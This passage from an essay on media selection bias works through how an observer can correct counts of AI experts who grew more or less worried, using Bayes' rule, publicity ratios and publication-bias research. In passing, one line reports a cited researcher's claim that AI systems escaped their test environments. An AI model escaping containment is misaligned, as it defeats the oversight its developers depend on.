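A filter much weaker than the break-even ratio can still matter, because there are only 15 cases. If experts had split evenly and there were no filter, the chance that 12 or more of the 15 would be worried is less than 2%. With a publicity ratio of only 2, that chance rises to about one in five.

The correction also makes her estimate depend heavily on the few calm cases. Each worried expert she hears of adds about 3 to the estimated total, and each calm one adds 20. If she learns that one of the three calm experts had never been worried, her estimate of 60 drops to 40, which is no longer a majority.

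The formula is unreliable when she hears of no calm cases. Suppose she hears of 12 worried experts and no calm ones. Zero divided by 0.05 is zero, so she would estimate 40 worried experts and no calm ones. But if 20 experts had become calmer, she would have a 36% chance of hearing about none of them. That chance would fall below 5% only if at least 59 had become calmer, well above the estimated 40 worried ones.

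### How much each case should count

The corrected ratio is a single best guess. To see how strongly the cases support it, the observer can use Bayes' rule and compare how well different possibilities predict what she heard. Let f be the fraction of all shifts that are toward concern. A publicized shift is then toward concern with probability

f·q_C ÷ (f·q_C + (1 − f)·q_O)

The top of the fraction stands for the worried experts who reach her and the bottom for everyone who reaches her.

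Suppose she wants to decide between f = 2/3, where most shifts are toward concern, and f = 1/3, where most are toward optimism. Without a filter, the formula gives the same values, 2/3 and 1/3, so each worried case is twice as likely under the first possibility and each calm case is twice as likely under the second. Together, the 12 worried cases and 3 calm cases favor f = 2/3 by 2¹²/2³ = 2⁹, or 512 to 1.

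With a publicity ratio of 6, most of the cases she hears about will be worried ones whether f is 2/3 or 1/3. The formula gives the chance of a worried case as 12/13 (92%) if f = 2/3 and 3/4 (75%) if f = 1/3, so each worried expert favors f = 2/3 by a factor of only 1.23. The chances of a calm case are 1/13 and 1/4, so each calm expert favors f = 1/3 by a factor of 3.25. Together, the twelve worried experts favor f = 2/3 by about 12 to 1, and the three calm experts favor f = 1/3 by about 34 to 1. All fifteen cases combined therefore favor f = 1/3 by about 2.8 to 1.

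So each case that goes against the filter counts for more. In this example, one calm expert balances nearly six worried ones. But 2.8 to 1 is far weaker evidence than 512 to 1. If she started out thinking the two possibilities were equally likely, she should now be only 74% confident that most shifts were toward optimism.

She won't know the publicity ratio exactly, either. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that there is no filter and that the ratio is 6. If she averages over both possibilities, the 15 cases favor f = 1/3 by about 1.08 to 1, so she learns almost nothing from them. She would then learn more from a good estimate of the ratio than from a few more stories about experts.

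She should give the extra weight only to calm cases that reached her through the same channel as the worried ones. If she found her three calm experts by searching safety forums for hopeful researchers, her search made calm cases more likely to reach her. She should then either search equally hard for worried researchers or leave the search results out of the count.

### Experts who move together

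Multiplying the factors for each case assumes that the cases are independent, which is often false because AI experts read the same reports and talk to one another.

Suppose the 12 worried experts form four groups of three, with each group reacting to a single report. If the observer counts each group as one case, she has 4 worried cases and 3 calm ones. Without a filter, these favor f = 2/3 over f = 1/3 by only 2 to 1. With a publicity ratio of 6, they favor f = 1/3 by about 15 to 1. The calm experts may share evidence too, since Leike, Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple had all been watching the same few companies' models. If she also counts these three as one case, the ratio in favor of f = 1/3 falls to about 1.4 to 1.

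Counting a group as one person goes too far, because three people who read the same report could have disagreed about it. Mathur and VanderWeele face a similar problem when one paper contributes several results. They allow those results to depend on each other in any way and assume only that different papers are independent. A reader can do something similar by grouping her cases by what changed each expert's mind and checking whether her conclusion still holds with one case per group.

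Selective publicity can change what experts believe as well as what the public hears about them, because some experts imitate the changes of mind that are publicized. No correction for publicity can fix this. Suppose 40 experts become more worried and 40 become calmer, each because of evidence they found themselves. At the rates above, the public hears about 12 of the worried experts and 2 of the calm ones. If each publicized case then persuades two more experts to follow, the totals become 64 worried and 44 calm. A perfect survey would correctly show a majority for concern, even though the original evidence was evenly balanced.

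### When being reported is itself a clue

The publicity ratio, treated so far as a fixed number, probably varies, because news outlets like surprises and what counts as surprising depends on what people already expect.

Nimark (2013), in *Man-Bites-Dog Business Cycles*, built an economic model around the newsroom saying that a dog biting a man isn't news but a man biting a dog is. He defines a man-bites-dog signal as a report that people are more likely to receive when the event is more unusual. His example is Movers, a Bloomberg Television segment on the few stocks whose prices changed most that day. If you hear a company named on Movers and then lose the sound, you know its price probably moved a lot, but not whether it rose or fell.

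Nimark derives the size of this effect from Bayes' rule:

odds among reported events = (reporting rate if unusual ÷ reporting rate if common) × true odds

This calculation reverses the correction for publicized shifts. In the example of 40 worried and 60 calm experts, multiplying 6 by 0.67 gives the observed 4.

Suppose that out of 100 researchers, 5 have changed their minds dramatically and 95 have barely moved, and that outlets report on 40% of the first group and 2% of the second. They then report on about two researchers from each group. A researcher in the news therefore has about a 50% chance of having changed her mind dramatically, compared with 5% for a researcher picked at random.

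A researcher's absence from the news is also evidence, though weaker, about whether she changed her mind. A researcher who isn't in the news has only about a 3% chance of having changed her mind dramatically, so avoiding selection neglect doesn't require assuming that many of these researchers did.

Nimark also shows that a vague report of this kind can leave people less certain than no report would, because they learn that something unusual has happened but not exactly what. A headline saying that a leading AI scientist has "changed his mind" might have this effect.

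When he fitted his model to American economic data, he found only what he calls "qualified support" for it. The model did better than a version without any public signals, but the best version had a public signal in every period, whether or not anything unusual had happened. That casts doubt on the model as an explanation of business cycles, though the formula still holds wherever unusual events are more likely to be reported.

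The publicity ratio alone doesn't show why outlets publicize one kind of shift more than the other. If outlets cared only about rarity, the rarer kind would always have the higher publicity rate, so a ratio of 6 would be evidence that shifts toward concern were rarer. If outlets simply preferred alarming stories, the ratio could be 6 however common those shifts were.

### How true reports can mislead

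Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023), in *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*, used computer simulations to study what readers come to believe when journalists select the evidence. In each simulation, the computer draws events from a bell curve, a journalist chooses which to report, and a reader updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule as if the reports were a fair sample. The reader sees 1,000 reports, and the researchers repeated each setup 1,000 times.

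When the journalist reported everything, readers ended up with accurate beliefs. The researchers then tried three habits of science journalism. Under hyperbole, the journalist exaggerates every event by some factor. Under extremity bias, the journalist reports accurately but covers only events far enough from what people consider normal. Under fair reporting, the journalist pairs every event on one side of normal with one from the other side.

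Extremity bias is the bias most relevant to changes of mind. Suppose each event is a change in one expert's worry, with positive numbers for shifts toward concern. The average change is +0.5, the standard deviation is 1, and journalists cover only changes larger than 1 in either direction. Mohseni and colleagues included all of these values in their simulations. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 69% of the experts have become more worried, but 82% of the experts in the news have. Readers come to think the average change was about +1.1, more than twice the true value.

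The publicity ratio in this example is about 2, even though the journalists ignore which way an expert moved. They cover only large changes, and because the average expert has become slightly more worried, large changes toward concern are more common than large changes toward optimism. A publicity ratio above 1 therefore doesn't show that journalists prefer bad news.

Every report in this example is also true. Mohseni and colleagues stress that leaving out dull events can mislead readers badly, though people usually consider it innocent compared with exaggeration.

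The effect is worse in readers with confirmation bias, who tend to ignore reports far from what they already believe. Under extremity bias, these readers hear only about the extremes, and they move toward the nearer one. Two readers who start with identical beliefs can end up on opposite sides because the reports reached them in a different order.

Balanced reporting can also hide which way most experts moved. If the news pairs every expert who became more worried with one who became less worried, the counts will be equal however many experts moved each way. To learn which change was more common, a reader who sees 10 of each would need to know how hard editors had to look for each side.

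### Rates that change as worry spreads

What counts as extreme in these simulations depends on what society considers normal. Mohseni and colleagues fix this neutral point at zero, but suggest letting it follow the public's beliefs as a next step.

In the AI example, suppose a year of frightening interviews has led the public to expect experts to become more worried by 1. Journalists still cover only changes that differ from the expected one by more than 1, which now means changes above +2 or below 0. They cover every expert who has become calmer but only about one in ten of those who have become more worried. This shift in public expectations alone lowers the publicity ratio from about 2 to about 0.1.

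Real newsrooms wouldn't switch so completely, but there is evidence that expectations affect coverage. Armona and colleagues, whose work on unemployment news showed the importance of surprise, also found that television gives a very large stock-market move less coverage when the market has been volatile than when it has been calm. By the same logic, the twentieth researcher to become frightened should be less newsworthy than the first.

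A wave of worry can also move the publicity rate in the opposite direction for a while, as probably happened after Coxon resigned. These cases suggest that publicity rates change as worry becomes common, though not always in the same direction.

A reader who ignores such changes can reach the opposite of the correct conclusion, even if her rates were once right. Suppose her 12 and 3 cases came in two waves.

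| | Publicized worried | Rate | Estimated worried | Publicized calm | Rate | Estimated calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 8 | 0.40 | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Autumn | 4 | 0.10 | 40 | 2 | 0.10 | 20 |
| Year | 12 | | 60 | 3 | | 40 |

The number of worried experts in the news halved between spring and autumn, while the number of experts becoming worried doubled. Over the whole year, 60 experts became more worried and 40 became calmer. Applying the earlier rates of 0.30 and 0.05 to the year's total would have given an estimate of 40 more worried and 60 calmer. It's safer to correct each period separately, even though each then has very few cases.

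### Finding the publicity ratio

Scientific journals also select which results to publish, and *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) describes one way to measure that selection using repeated experiments. Suppose researchers rerun every experiment in a set of published papers. If journals had no preference for statistically significant results, experiments that were significant only the first time would be about as common as those that were significant only the second time. If there are 50 of the first kind and 5 of the second, the journals were ten times as likely to publish a significant result as an insignificant one.

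This method suggested that significant results in experimental economics and psychology were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. A second method, applied to research on minimum wages, suggested that publication favored studies finding that a higher minimum wage significantly reduces employment, by a factor of about 3.

Neither method transfers directly to AI experts. Nobody can rerun a change of mind, and the second method relies on differences in the precision of studies, which have no obvious equivalent among people. But Andrews and Kasy also prove that researchers can estimate only the ratio of publication rates from published results, not the rates themselves. The same limit applies to correcting a count of experts, but the ratio is enough to show which way most of them moved.

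They also discuss the simpler case in which researchers know about the unpublished studies, and this one does have an equivalent for experts. The researcher fixes the list of studies first and then checks which were published. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits did this in *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014) with 221 experiments from a single American research program. According to a summary by the science editors' association EASE, *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), about 60% of the strong results were published and only 20% of the null results, so strong results were about three times as likely to be published.

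Antidepressant research shows that the correction can work well but can also fail. Drug companies must register every trial they plan to use in seeking approval in the United States, so the regulator knows about the unpublished ones. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* covers 105 such trials. The regulator judged 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. Companies and researchers published 52 of the positive trials (98%) and 25 of the negative or questionable ones (48%).

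Someone who saw only the published trials would count about two positive trials for every negative one. Dividing each count by its publication rate gives the original 53 positive and 52 negative trials, which is guaranteed because the rates were calculated from the same list.

But ten of the negative trials were published as positive. Their reports left out unfavorable outcomes or changed the main outcome. A reader relying on the journals would have counted 62 positive trials and 15 negative ones. Dividing by the same rates now gives about 63 and 31, or two to one, when the true split was almost exactly even. The correction accounts for missing cases but not for mislabeled ones, such as an expert who moves his dates later and appears under a headline about the end of humanity.

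Even a large fixed list of AI experts might leave the publicity ratio uncertain. If 24 of 400 newly worried experts and 2 of 400 newly calm ones appeared in the news, the best estimate of the ratio would be 12. But because only two calm experts appeared, any ratio from about 3 to 100 would be compatible with the result. That range includes the break-even ratio of 4.

Sorting the cases by how they became public would help. Suppose outlets cover half of all resignations and one in twenty essays, whichever way the expert's view changed. If 10 of the 12 worried experts resigned and 2 wrote essays, they represent 20 resignations and 40 essays. If 1 of the 3 calm experts resigned and 2 wrote essays, they represent 2 resignations and 40 essays. This gives an estimate of 60 worried experts and 42 calm ones, without assuming that outlets prefer alarm.

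Until somebody measures how often shifts in each direction are publicized, an observer can give a range and the break-even ratio. If she has counted 12 shifts toward concern and 3 away from it, she can say that most shifts were toward concern unless these were at least four times as likely to reach her. If she thinks they were between 2 and 10 times as likely to reach her, their share of all shifts is between 29% and 67%. This range is wide, but it is more informative than saying only that experts are growing more worried or that the media are biased.

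### Are hidden optimists too convenient?

Anyone who dislikes a warning can claim that there is a crowd of unseen, calmer experts, and no head count can rule this out. Mathur and VanderWeele can sometimes show that a medical finding would hold under any amount of the selection they consider, because even the studies that journals disfavor point the same way. But in a count of mind-changes, the disfavored cases point the opposite way by definition, so a large enough publicity ratio can always overturn the majority.

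But the person making the claim has to say how large the ratio is. Canceling a lead of 12 worried experts to 3 optimists would take more than nine hidden optimists, because some worried experts are hidden too. If 30% of the worried reach the public, there are 40 of them altogether, and it would take 37 hidden optimists to balance them.

The ratio should also stay the same when new cases arrive, unless something has happened to change it. If the count grows from 12 shifts toward concern and 3 toward optimism to 30 and 3, the break-even ratio rises from 4 to 10. Someone who said the ratio was 5 should now accept that most shifts are toward concern. If he raises his figure to 11 without such a reason, he is choosing the number to fit his conclusion. Others can also test his claim, because if it is right, a confidential survey of the same kind of experts should find the people who became more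 optimistic without making news.

The correction applies only to the count. Jacob Coxon, for example, points to AI systems that escaped from their test environments, and whether those escapes happened does not depend on how many researchers are calm.

### What if the filter favors good news?

Selection may also favor reassuring news. Companies have money and staff for announcing that their models behave well, and a worried employee may keep quiet to protect a career. Mohseni and colleagues describe industrial propagandists, who select real scientific evidence that suits their employers, as particularly harmful. In the antidepressant trials, the missing results were the ones that were bad for the companies. Andrews and Kasy found that the usual preference for significant results seemed to reverse in a review of deworming programs. Studies appeared more likely to be included when they found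 no significant effect on children's weight, though the data were too noisy to rule out that there was no selection.

The formula also works when the ratio is below 1. If the ratio were 0.5, the observed 12 to 3 would mean eight worried experts for every calm one, and the news would understate the alarm.

Both filters can operate at once, at different stages. Suppose 10% of worried employees speak up and outlets report 80% of those who do, while 40% of calm employees speak up and outlets report 10% of them. The overall publicity rates are then 8% and 4%, a ratio of 2, even though worried employees are much more likely to stay silent. If only 3% of worried employees spoke up, their rate would fall to 2.4% and the ratio to 0.6. The observed ratio of 4 to 1 would then imply a true ratio of nearly 7 to 1.

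Complaints about alarmist newspapers and about silenced employees can both be right. Nobody has collected the figures needed to tell which effect is larger. Their relative size may also differ between newspapers, company blogs and safety forums, so it makes sense to correct the count for each channel separately before combining them, without counting the same expert twice.

### Shouldn't reasons count for more than numbers?

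Readers who can judge the experts' arguments should give them more weight than the count. If Alex Turner is right that his theorem about power-seeking doesn't describe real AI systems, it doesn't matter how many people agree with him. One person is enough to make an argument, and hearing it from 40 experts doesn't make it 40 times as strong, so arguments can still be useful when selective coverage has made the count unreliable.

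An argument can reach a reader only if someone gets to make it. Suppose there are five good reasons for growing more worried and five for growing calmer, and each expert gives one of the five for their side at random. A reader who hears from 12 worried experts and 3 calm ones will encounter, on average, 4.7 of the reasons for worry and 2.4 of the reasons for calm. Even if she weighs them all fairly, she may lean toward concern because she never heard about half of the case for calm.

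A reader who is missing two or three arguments needs to find them, and one long essay by a well-informed optimist might contain them all. Multiplying the number of calm experts by 20 can correct a lopsided count, but it won't supply the missing arguments.

For readers who can't judge the arguments, a corrected count is better than an uncorrected one, but it's still a substitute for the reasons.

### The share who moved and the chance of catastrophe

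Even a perfectly corrected count only shows how many experts moved in each direction. It doesn't show how far they moved.

Suppose the 40 worried experts each raised their p(doom) from 5% to 20%, and the 60 calm ones each lowered theirs from 10% to 8%. Most of these experts became less worried, yet their average estimate rose from 8% to 12.8%. Readers would draw opposite conclusions about whether experts were growing more hopeful, depending on whether they saw only the head count or only the average.

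One reason to expect this pattern among experts who think catastrophe unlikely is that an expert's 10% estimate can fall by at most 10 points but rise by up to 90. If her estimate is sensible, she shouldn't expect new evidence to move it up or down on average, so she should expect frequent small falls and rare large rises. For example, it might have a 90% chance of falling to 5% and a 10% chance of rising to 55%, which average out to 10%.

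If 100 experts were in this position and each received separate evidence, about 90 would become slightly calmer and 10 would become much more worried. Counting heads would suggest growing optimism, although their average p(doom) hadn't changed. A newspaper that covered only the ten would badly misrepresent which way most experts were moving. But it would be reporting the largest changes, as we would expect from Nimark's model, and a reader could have good reason to want to know about those first.

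The experts can all be wrong together, so their average isn't the probability of catastrophe either. To draw a conclusion about the danger, the reader has to estimate how much more likely the experts' changes of mind would be if AI were heading for catastrophe than if it weren't. Suppose she starts with a 10% probability of catastrophe and learns that 60 of the 100 experts who changed their minds became calmer. If she thinks this is 1.5 times as likely if AI is safe as if it is heading for catastrophe, her estimate should fall to about 7%. She has to choose the 1.5 by judging how well experts can foresee the danger, because the formulas for publicity can't provide it.
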